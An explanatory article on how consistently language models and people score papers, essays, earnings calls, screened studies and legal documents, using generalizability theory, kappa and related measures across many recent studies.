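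In the abstract study, the three models also agreed with each other more than with the human reviewers when rating the impact of the research. The ICC among the models was 0.76, but the ICC with the human reviewers was 0.31 for Claude, 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for Gemini. The human reviewers agreed poorly with each other on the more subjective criteria, which limits how well any model could agree with them. The models may have misjudged impact in the same way, or they may have applied the rubric more uniformly than the human reviewers did.

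Scientists' comments in the study by Kim and colleagues suggest that models could share errors when they don't know a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce the analysis. According to the scientist who commented on this criticism, CERN keeps this material internal, and authors are not expected to share it. Other models that don't know this could make the same complaint, and an editor might take their agreement as confirmation. The comments don't show how often this happens.

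None of the three models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested gave clearly higher scores to papers chosen for talks than to those chosen for posters, while the human reviewers did. This doesn't necessarily mean the models share an error. The conference had the human scores when it chose the talks, so they were bound to fit the choice better. A second group of human reviewers might have done little better than the models, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 barely agreed on the very best papers.

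Some newer models also appear to respond to the same qualities as people. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared individual reviewers' rankings of 99 ICLR 2027 papers with the average rating of two human reviewers. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a third human reviewer. On another 119 papers, it was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for a human reviewer. Errors that only the models share could not produce these correlations, so the models' ratings at least partly reflect qualities that human reviewers also recognize.

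## Generalizability theory: separating the sources of disagreement

When two models give a paper different scores, one may be stricter overall, one may penalize this paper's particular faults more heavily, or the scores may differ by chance from run to run. An agreement coefficient combines these causes, although they need different remedies. Subtracting points from the more lenient model's scores corrects for strictness, and averaging over more runs reduces chance variation, but neither removes a consistent difference in how the models judge a particular paper. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each source contributes to the disagreement. Researchers can then use these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more runs or more models.

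### Estimating the components

The method starts with a choice of facets, the conditions of measurement that could have been different. Suppose they are the model and the run. In a crossed design every model scores every document, here several times. The score that model m gives document d on run r is

X_dmr = μ + α_d + β_m + γ_dm + ε_dmr

where μ is the overall average, α_d is the document's quality as the models see it on average, β_m is the model's severity, γ_dm is the model's lasting reaction to this particular document, and ε_dmr is the chance variation in one run. The variances of the last four terms are the variance components, and an experiment that estimates them is a generalizability study, or G-study.

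The table shows invented scores for three papers, two models and two runs.

| Paper | Model 1, first run | Model 1, second run | Model 2, first run | Model 2, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An analysis of variance gives a mean square (MS) for each source: 16 for documents, 12 for models, 4 for the combination of document and model, and 1.33 for runs. The larger mean squares also contain noise from the smaller sources, so we subtract it. With n_d documents, n_m models and n_r runs per model,

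var(run) = MS_run = 1.33

var(document × model) = (MS_dm − MS_run) / n_r = 1.33

var(model) = (MS_m − MS_dm) / (n_d n_r) = 1.33

var(document) = (MS_d − MS_dm) / (n_m n_r) = 3

Three papers and two models are far too few for trustworthy estimates, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.

The model has to generate a new response for each repeated run. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine models score chatbot answers three times each, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier responses. The variance between runs appeared to be zero until Anand noticed that the response identifiers matched.

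### Predicting the reliability of other designs

A decision study, or D-study, uses the components to predict the reliability of an average over any number of models and runs. The generalizability coefficient G applies when only the ranking of the documents matters:

G = var(document) / [var(document) + var(document × model)/n_m + var(run)/(n_m n_r)]

The dependability coefficient Φ applies when the scores themselves matter, for example because a conference has a fixed cutoff. It also counts severity as error:

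Φ = var(document) / [var(document) + var(model)/n_m + var(document × model)/n_m + var(run)/(n_m n_r)]

For one model and one run, the invented scores give G = 3 / 5.67 = 0.53 and Φ = 3 / 7 = 0.43. These are the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC for a single reviewer. Adding models shrinks every error term, but adding runs shrinks only the last one, so G for one model cannot exceed 3 / 4.33 = 0.69 however often we rerun it.

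The formula for G assumes that the same models score every document. If each document gets its own reviewers, as in human peer review, differences in reviewer severity also affect the ranking, so the formula for Φ applies to both purposes.

Both coefficients also treat the models as a sample from a larger set of possible models. A conference committed to a single model may only want to know whether that model would rank the papers the same way again. In that case, the model's lasting tendency to score particular papers higher or lower than other models would counts as part of the true score, and the test-retest reliability of one run is (3 + 1.33) / 5.67 = 0.76.

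We can add prompt wording as a third facet. With n_w wordings, the error in the ranking becomes

var(document × model)/n_m + var(document × wording)/n_w + var(document × model × wording)/(n_m n_w) + var(run)/(n_m n_w n_r)

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crosses several models with three prompt styles. The prompts account for little of the variance compared with other sources.

### Twelve models grade 2,377 essays

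In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran a G-study of essay grading, with the hypotheses and tests fixed before data collection. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, three times at a temperature of 0.7. They marked five criteria from 0 to 200, for a total of up to 1,000. Each essay already had one human score from a website that corrects practice essays. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had marked independently. The provider of the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, had withdrawn access by then. The project took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

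On the Portuguese essays, all twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models differed little by this measure. Their average scores differed much more, from 30 points above the human average for Llama 3.3 to 189 points below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other ten models also scored below the human average. The human scores are a weak standard, since nobody knows who gave them or how many people did, but the 219-point range between models does not depend on them.

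The English essays allow a comparison with trained raters. The last two columns give the typical difference (root mean square) in points, and the point scale varies from set to set.

| Essay set | Severity gap between the two human raters | Range of severity among 11 models | Typical difference between the human raters | Best model's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% of the scale | 33% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
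| 2 | 0.8% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 15% | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 1.0% | 23% | 2.74 | 2.63 |

The standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the models as between the two people. Unlike the range, it allows for there being eleven models and only two people. Sunkavalli had predicted that the best model would come as close to the human scores as two trained raters come to each other, but it did so on only one of the four sets.

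The models ranked essays better than they scored them. Across the four sets, the best model's correlation with one human rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while a second human rater's correlation with the first ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On set 8, the best model's correlation was higher than the second rater's.

### More runs or more models?

Sunkavalli estimated the following components for the Portuguese essays. The first row combines differences between essays on the same exam question (13,716) with differences between the eight questions (836).

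| Source | Variance | Share | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and exam question | 14,552 | 60.1% | 121 |
| Model (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Model × exam question | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Model × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

If we rerun one model, everything except the run component repeats. Its severity is the same for every essay and doesn't affect the ranking, so test-retest reliability is (14,552 + 245 + 3,471) / 20,145, or about 0.91. For a model drawn at random, only the first component counts as true score. Reliability then falls to 14,552 / 20,145 = 0.72 for ranking and 14,552 / 24,193 = 0.60 for the scores themselves. The same formulas give the reliability of other designs:

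| Design | Ranking (G) | Scores (Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One model, ten runs | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| One model, unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Two models, one run each | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Three models, one run each | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ten models, one run each | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Ten runs of one model cost about as much as one run each of ten similarly priced models but are far less reliable. Even two models run once each are more reliable than one model run any number of times.

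Sunkavalli also reports φ(k) for each model, which reaches 0.80 with one run for nine models and with two runs for the other three. φ(k) differs from the Φ in the table because it has no term for severity or for other models, so it measures only how consistent a model is across runs. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model, but changed no model's severity by more than 9 points.

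These figures don't measure accuracy, because the "true score" in a G-study is the average that all eligible models would give, and that average may be wrong. The twelve models' average was about 88 points below the human scores, and adding more models of the same kind would make it more stable but no closer to the human scores. The gap was larger on one of the English sets, where the eleven models' essay scores were on average 31% of the scale below those of the trained raters.

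The same limit applies to the ranking. The variance components imply that two different models' scores correlate at about 0.72, but a model's three-run average correlated with the human scores at only 0.52 on average. If each model's peculiarities are unrelated to the human scores, the combined scores of ten models would correlate with the human scores at about 0.58. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from errors in the human scores.

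The projections also depend on which models count as eligible. Sunkavalli's twelve include three versions of Claude Sonnet, two of Claude Opus and three Amazon Nova models, so they are not really twelve independent draws. In Anand's study, where models scored answers to MT-Bench questions, the highest possible G for ranking chatbots with a single judge was 0.60 when the eligible judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 when they were six current models. A coefficient for "AI reviewers" therefore means little unless the study lists the models it covers.

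### New rubrics and new versions

A model's severity can depend on the rubric's wording and the kind of score requested. Sunkavalli had eleven models score some essays again with a reworded rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the models from strictest to most lenient barely changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. In English, tau was 0.56, below the minimum of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate marks changed a model's severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

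Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern comes from sorting the essays by their human scores, because essays that a person happened to overrate are more likely to land in the top fifth. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. The models still scored good and bad essays closer together than that rater did on two sets, but not on the third, and they scored them further apart on the fourth.

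Replacing a model with a newer version changed its severity in all five cases that Sunkavalli tested, by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two updates from Sonnet 4 to 4.6 moved scores in opposite directions, so knowing how one update changed the scores doesn't help predict the effect of the next. If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the second group would appear to score 133 points lower, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if both groups were equally good. All the models ran on one company's platform, so hardware or software changes there could have contributed to the shifts.

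Weighted kappa with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, falling by about 0.11 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rising by about 0.15 between the Nova models. Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to be "silent", leaving kappa unchanged. A school that tracks kappa might therefore notice a new version, but kappa doesn't show whether the grades went up or down. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays and comparing the averages would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably takes about 100 essays.

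### Calibrating models on human-scored essays

The simplest way to correct for severity is to have a model score some human-marked essays, then add the average difference to all its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on held-out essays. Without calibration, the models' typical error against the human scores was 191 points. Calibrating on 10 essays reduced it to 167, and calibrating on 100 reduced it to 160. Also adjusting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154, but this further gain was too small to be sure of. Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 essays, and most of the error remains because calibration doesn't change how a model ranks the essays.

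The effect on pass-or-fail decisions is larger. Judged by the human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of all essays.

Differences in severity did not clearly affect which model looked best. Sunkavalli ranked the models by weighted kappa before and after correcting for severity, and 16 pairs of models swapped places. The largest reversal involved a difference of 0.029, while chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test could have detected only reversals larger than about 0.11, so smaller real reversals remain possible.

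Another planned test had no clear outcome. It measured the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. The original comparison suggested a stronger halo effect in models than in trained raters, but it compared models' marks on Portuguese essays with people's marks on English ones. When models and people marked the same English essays, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking about each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo effect.

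### When human raters are more consistent

In the previous section, models agreed with each other about papers and abstracts more than people did. In grading exam writing, people can agree more than models. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two experienced raters and seven models score 120 texts from 0 to 6. Thirty American college students of Chinese had each written two stories and two emails for a version of the AP Chinese exam.

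The object of measurement here is the student, and the task and the rater are both facets. For scores averaged over two tasks of each type and two raters, G was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The average correlation between two raters on the same task was 0.75 for people and 0.54 for models on stories, and 0.85 for people and 0.65 for models on emails.

The variance components show that the models differed from one another less in severity than the human raters did, but more in how they ranked the students. The largest gap was in the residual, which was 0.31 for models and 0.07 for people on the stories, and 0.40 and 0.09 on the emails. The study had only one score per model for each text, so the residual combines a model's stable responses to particular texts with variation between runs. Averaging several runs might have narrowed the gap.

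The study is small, and two human raters are too few to estimate precisely how much such raters differ. The models, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, are now old. The comparison also depends on who the human raters are. These two had marked the exam before and followed its official guidelines, while scientists who referee papers rarely get comparable training.

High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a reliable score for the student. The human raters' scores for the same email correlated at 0.85, but if the score is meant to measure how well a student writes emails in general, the reliability of one rater's score for one email falls to 0.54, because students who did well on one email often did worse on the other.

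Song and colleagues also estimated the reliability of panels that mix people and models. One person and two models were more reliable than three models. For emails, one person and one model were more reliable than one person and two models, because the second model reduced the person's share of the average from a half to a third. Adding a reviewer can therefore lower reliability if that reviewer is noisier than the rest and all scores count equally.

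### Seven models read earnings calls

Models also disagree on tasks other than grading. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and the clarity of managers' answers to analysts' questions. The models received identical instructions and ran at temperature 0.

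On average, differences between calls accounted for 34% of the variance, severity for 33%, and the residual for 32%. Severity's share was about twice that in the Portuguese essays. The residual again includes variation between runs, because each model scored each call once.

For the average of all seven models, G averaged 0.84 across the 13 measures and Φ averaged 0.72. G reached 0.80 for ten measures, but Φ for only five.

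| Measure | Share of variance between calls | G, seven models | Φ, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The specificity ratio had the most explicit rule. The models had to count names, dates, amounts and similar details, then divide by the number of words. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, which ordinary software can produce without error, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A precise rubric can thus reduce agreement if it requires something the models do badly.

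For political risk, two models gave more than 99% of the calls a score of zero, much like reviewer C with its constant 6. Boustanifar and Mansouri left both models out of the results for that measure.

Disagreement between the models seems to come largely from the models rather than from ambiguity in the calls. If ambiguity were the cause, analysts and investors should also disagree more about the same calls, but Boustanifar and Mansouri found no such relationship with later analyst forecasts or trading. The findings may not apply to peer review, where reviewers judge quality instead of measuring features of a text.

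### Does averaging work as well as predicted?

Researchers can check a D-study's predictions about agreement. Anand divided the nine judges into groups of two or three, treated each group's average as a single judge, and estimated the variance components again. In theory, averaging k judges divides the variance of their particular reactions by k. The observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.01.

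Severity also behaves as the formulas predict. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer benchmark questions and then judge all the answers. Adding questions or answers did not reduce the effect of a strict judge on a model's average score. They propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and their differences in severity cancel out.

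They compared this rotation with other ways of spending five judgments per question on MT-Bench, using the average of all five judges as the standard. With a single judge for everything, the wrong model came first 51% of the time. That rate was 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each answer, 27% with all five judging the same answer, and 20% with the five rotated over five answers.

Rotation would not suit a conference that wants to rank individual papers. It evens out severity in an average over many documents, but each paper would still have a strict or a lenient judge. On the Portuguese essays, rotating the models so that only one grades each essay would lower the reliability of the ranking from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues also point out that rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

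Predictions about accuracy are less successful. A majority vote over several runs should be more accurate than a single run if the runs make independent errors and are right more often than not. Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) tested this by running the same model several times on pairs of answers. Errors in different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

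That example is unusual because the model was right less than half the time. Five independent votes with the same accuracy would have produced a correct majority only about 43% of the time. The results for all the same-model juries on that benchmark are better evidence. Predictions of their accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

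The essay components similarly suggest that rerunning a model mostly repeats its mistakes. Relative to the average of all models, 81% of the error variance comes from a model's severity and lasting reactions, which stay the same between runs. The 11 runs that Yagubyan needed for a stable majority recover the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Different models have more independent errors, but not as independent as a D-study of accuracy would require. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel carries as much information as

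n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this gives 2.2, and no number of similar models could bring it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong for 9% of these.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that panels add little. However, identifying the best model requires the human labels. A conference that doesn't know which model is best would do better to compare the panel with a model picked at random. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so by that fairer comparison the panel was 4.5 points better.

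*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, whose ten votes together were worth about 3.5 independent votes on one set of chatbot answers and 2.9 to 3.4 on two others. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Like the Spearman–Brown formula in the previous section, a G-study based only on model scores counts shared errors as true differences between documents, which raises G and Φ. Detecting these errors requires an outside standard, such as human scores or papers with known flaws.

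Where researchers have such a standard, averaging over models usually improves agreement with it, but by less than one would expect from the reliability coefficients. When Messing averaged 1-to-5 ratings of paired chatbot answers over three models and five prompt wordings, agreement with human votes on the better answer rose from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the models chose between the answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%. In Anand's analysis of scores for automatic summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised G from 0.71 to 0.96, while Kendall's tau with the ranking by three human experts rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

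## Models and people in evidence screening and legal document review

In evidence screening and legal review, reviewers mostly sort documents into two categories instead of scoring them. For a systematic review, they first screen titles and abstracts, then the full texts of the studies that look relevant. In a lawsuit, lawyers mark each document as responsive (within the scope of the other side's request) or non-responsive.

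Reviewers usually reject far more documents than they keep. Breese, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Neurotoxic and Behavioral Outcomes*, screened 3,264 articles on industrial chemicals called PCBs and kept 35. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes a review of 1.6 million items by 225 attorneys after the US government asked about Verizon's purchase of the phone company MCI. The review took four months and cost $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over about 11% of the items.

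A missed document usually does more harm than a false alarm. Researchers rarely look again at a study they excluded at the first step, and a later check removes most of the ones included by mistake. In a lawsuit, a judge can tell the jury that it may assume the missing documents would have hurt the party that failed to produce them. Both fields therefore report recall, the share of relevant documents that a reviewer finds (medical researchers call it sensitivity), separately from precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really are. κ doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and for a given error rate it is lower when one category is rare.

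### How well people screen studies

To avoid missing relevant studies, two people usually screen every record independently. In the reviews covered by *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, a record went on to the next step if either person included it. In a randomized trial, people screening alone missed 13% of relevant studies (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*). If two people each missed 13% and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 1.7% (0.13²) of the relevant studies. The real figure is probably higher, because a vague abstract can mislead both people.

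*Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing* (Hanegraaf et al., 2024) found that few reviews report how well their screeners agreed. The reported figures vary widely. In *A rapid review of the barriers and facilitators*, which covers veterans' access to mental health care, seven screeners agreed on 97.2% of abstracts, with a κ of 0.74. Together, these figures imply that they included only about 6% of the records. The two screeners for *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* had a κ of 0.63 on abstracts and 0.75 on full texts. For *Real-World Evidence of 3D Printing of Personalised Paediatric Medicines*, one pair of screeners had a κ of 1 and another pair had 0.38.

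Hanegraaf and colleagues suggest using human agreement as a minimum standard for reviews that use machine learning. One problem is that researchers may be more willing to publish a high κ than a low one, which would make human agreement look higher than it is in ordinary practice. Another is that two screeners can agree well and still miss the same studies.

### Models and people on the same records

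Breese and colleagues had two researchers and ChatGPT-4o screen the same records. κ among all three was 0.73 for abstracts and 0.64 for the methods sections of the 360 articles that passed. On the abstracts, the two researchers agreed best with each other, but on the methods sections, one researcher and the model agreed best. In this review, ChatGPT agreed with the researchers roughly as well as another person might have.

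Even so, the three screeners chose quite different sets of abstracts. All three selected only 276 of the 579 abstracts that at least one of them chose. ChatGPT selected the fewest, 348, compared with 443 and 482 for the researchers. The team dropped the 161 abstracts that only one screener had selected. This saves work but is riskier than the rule of keeping any abstract that either person includes.

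Breese and colleagues don't report a rerun of the model. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, had three models screen 165 abstracts about infections after joint replacement, then repeated the process three weeks later with the same prompt. The human reviewers had kept 26 of the abstracts. The counts in the study give these results:

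| Model | Decisions that changed | Included at least once | Included both times | κ between runs | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41 | 71 | 30 | 0.43 | 90% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 9 | 21 | 12 | 0.70 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 23 | 12 | 0.65 | 46% |

Shin and colleagues report that 96% of exclusions overlapped between the two runs for both GPT-5 Pro and Gemini. A large overlap was almost inevitable because both models excluded about nine in ten abstracts. Of the abstracts that each model included in at least one run, it included only a little over half in both.

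The two models with more repeatable decisions also missed about half of the studies that people had kept. GPT-5's decisions changed far more often between runs, but it found most of those studies. GPT-5 was therefore the better screener for a researcher mainly worried about missing studies.

GPT-5's two runs also show why κ can be misleading here. Its κ with the human decisions rose from 0.45 in the first run to 0.60 in the second because it made fewer errors in total. Wrongly included studies fell from 37 to 17, but missed studies, the errors that matter most, rose from one of 26 to four.

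On the study's 26 full texts, GPT-5 Pro's κ with the human decisions rose from 0.40 in the first run to 0.92 in the second. In a set this small, that is a drop from eight errors to one. Gemini's κ was 0.84 both times. These values measure each run's agreement with people, not agreement between the runs. The runs were three weeks apart, so a change at the provider could have caused some of the differences, and the study can't separate this from random variation.

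### What batch size does to a range of kappas

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted evidence screening method for systematic reviews in environmental research*, conclude that a model screened more consistently than three human experts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on the experts' decisions about studies of land use and bacteria in streams. On abstracts, κ with the experts' consensus ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 for the model and from 0.24 to 1.00 for the individual experts.

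These ranges come from different procedures. The model screened the same 40 articles 15 times. The experts screened 130 articles in four rounds, with new articles each time, and revised the criteria between rounds. The experts' range therefore includes chance differences between the sets of articles, while the model's does not.

This luck can be large in small batches. The standard error of κ is approximately

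SE = √(p_a(1 − p_a) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of articles, p_a the agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a screener always has an 80% chance of matching the consensus, and half the articles qualify, so that the true κ is 0.60. If the rounds were of equal size, each had about 32 articles, which gives a standard error of 0.14. Three people in four rounds produce twelve kappas, and twelve such figures would typically span about 0.46, for example from 0.37 to 0.83, even if nobody's skill ever changed. With 320 articles per round, the span would shrink to about 0.15.

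The experts' actual range was wider, at 0.76. The changing criteria and real differences between the experts probably each account for part of the excess. On the 40 test articles, one expert had a κ of 0.90 with the consensus and the others had about 0.6. To compare consistency fairly, the experts would have to screen the same 40 articles again, or the model would have to screen each of the four rounds once under that round's criteria.

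The model's 15 runs agreed well with one another, with a κ of 0.81 on abstracts and 0.78 on full texts. Testing 16 combinations of temperature and a related sampling setting made little difference. But on full texts, a majority vote of the runs missed 7 of the 18 relevant articles.

The comparison with the consensus also gives both the experts and the model advantages. The experts helped form the consensus, which raises their scores. The model had learned from other decisions by the same experts, and its main score came from 15 votes instead of one.

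Both rerun studies kept the prompt wording fixed within each screening stage, so their figures don't measure how many decisions a reworded prompt would change.

### Rating the risk of bias

Cochrane, an organization that publishes medical reviews, has two widely used tools for rating the risk of bias in randomized trials. With the older one, RoB 1, reviewers rate the risk as low, unclear or high in each of seven areas, such as whether the researchers reported only some of their results. RoB 2, from 2019, covers five areas and adds an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

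Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models on 100 trials for each risk-of-bias tool and compared the models' ratings with those in published reviews. A second researcher then repeated every assessment from a new account. The table shows agreement (κ).

| Model | RoB 1, with people | RoB 1, between runs | RoB 2, with people | RoB 2, between runs |
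|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

People do not agree much better on RoB 2. Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical κ values of 0.15 to 0.20 for trained reviewers. The models' figures are too imprecise to show a clear difference from that range. Gemini's 95% interval, for example, runs from −0.04 to 0.31.

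The table's figures for models and people measure different things. The models' κ of 0.34 (DeepSeek) to 0.52 is agreement between runs of the same model, while the 0.20 for people is agreement between different people. The study has no figure for people who rate the same trials twice, so it doesn't show whether models are more consistent than people. The models' κ is also low for a rerun on the same documents with the same prompt.

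The dispute over κ and Gwet's coefficients also affects which model a research team would choose. On RoB 2, the four models' kappas are close together, but AC2 ranges from 0.17 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.45 for Gemini. A team that chose its model by AC2 would therefore pick Gemini, even though Gemini recognized only 5% of the trials that people had rated as high risk, which are the ones the team most needs to find. ChatGPT recognized 55% of them.

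Much of the disagreement seems to come from the models judging trials more severely than people did. Three of the models flagged at least some concerns in 94% to 98% of the trials where people had done so, but they also flagged many that people considered sound. The models often failed to find the trial's protocol, the plan researchers publish in advance, which a reviewer needs to check for selective reporting. Nyrhi and colleagues used the human rating for selective reporting where a protocol was missing and recalculated the overall ratings. κ stayed at about 0.05 for ChatGPT and rose to 0.19 for DeepSeek, so missing protocols explain little of the overall disagreement.

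Agreement also depends heavily on the risk-of-bias tool. Nyrhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a version of ChatGPT reached a κ above 0.8 on a modified Cochrane tool, and other work in which ChatGPT-4o reached only about 0.2 on RoB 2.

### Lawyers reviewing the same documents

Roitblat and colleagues used the Verizon case to compare lawyers with software. About two years after the original review, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents. Two companies also ran their classification systems on 1.8 million documents. These systems used older techniques, not large language models. The table is calculated from the study's counts.

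| Reviews compared | Agreement | κ | Originally responsive documents marked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and team A | 75.6% | 0.16 | 49% |
| Original and team B | 72.0% | 0.15 | 54% |
| Team A and team B | 70.3% | 0.24 | |
| Original and system C | 83.2% | 0.25 | 46% |
| Original and system D | 83.6% | 0.29 | 53% |

The systems agreed with the original review better than the new teams did, and Roitblat and colleagues conclude that software can reasonably replace human review. The teams and the systems each found roughly half of the documents that the original lawyers had marked responsive. The systems did better only because they marked fewer of the other documents, as the last column shows. The new teams marked 24% and 29% of all documents as responsive, the systems 16% and 17%, and the original lawyers about 10%.

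The study has commercial ties. Roitblat worked for OrcaTec, a vendor in this field, and Oot was a senior litigator at Verizon. One of the systems also used the new teams' decisions, so the comparison was not fully independent.

A larger comparison of human teams came from a company choosing a review provider. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analyzed how five providers and two law firms judged the same 12,130 groups of emails and attachments. Every team had the same training, but the share they marked responsive ranged from 23% to 54%. Agreement between pairs of teams ranged from a κ of 0.34 to 0.70. Of the 7,960 groups that at least one team marked responsive, only 1,063 were marked responsive by all seven. Barnett and Godjevac worked for Autonomy, which sold services in this field, and they recommend giving software a larger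 role.

Barnett and Godjevac were puzzled that Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had found overlaps of only 42% to 49% between people judging search results, when their own teams agreed on 75% of documents on average. The figures differ because Voorhees's overlap leaves out documents that both people rejected. It divides the number of documents that both marked relevant by the number that at least one of them did. Two of Barnett and Godjevac's teams that agreed on 75% of the material had an overlap of 55%. Teams A and B in the Verizon study had an overlap of 28%.

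### Difference of opinion or mistake?

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreements between lawyers are mistakes. If lawyers disagreed because the request was ambiguous, no review could be called right. The paper uses a 2009 research exercise in which law students and contract attorneys judged 49,285 documents against seven mock requests. Teams taking part in the exercise could appeal any judgment to a senior lawyer, who had written guidelines for that request. The teams appealed 2,976 judgments and won 89% of the appeals.

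Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned judgments. In their view, the senior lawyer was clearly right about nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong about 5%, and only the remaining 5% were open to argument. In one of their examples of a clear mistake, a reviewer had marked an email containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" as about the destruction of documents.

This is decent evidence that careless errors are common, but it probably understates how many documents are debatable. Teams had most reason to appeal when they expected to win, so borderline documents may have been left out of the sample. Both researchers had also been closely involved in the exercise, and one was the senior lawyer for one of the requests.

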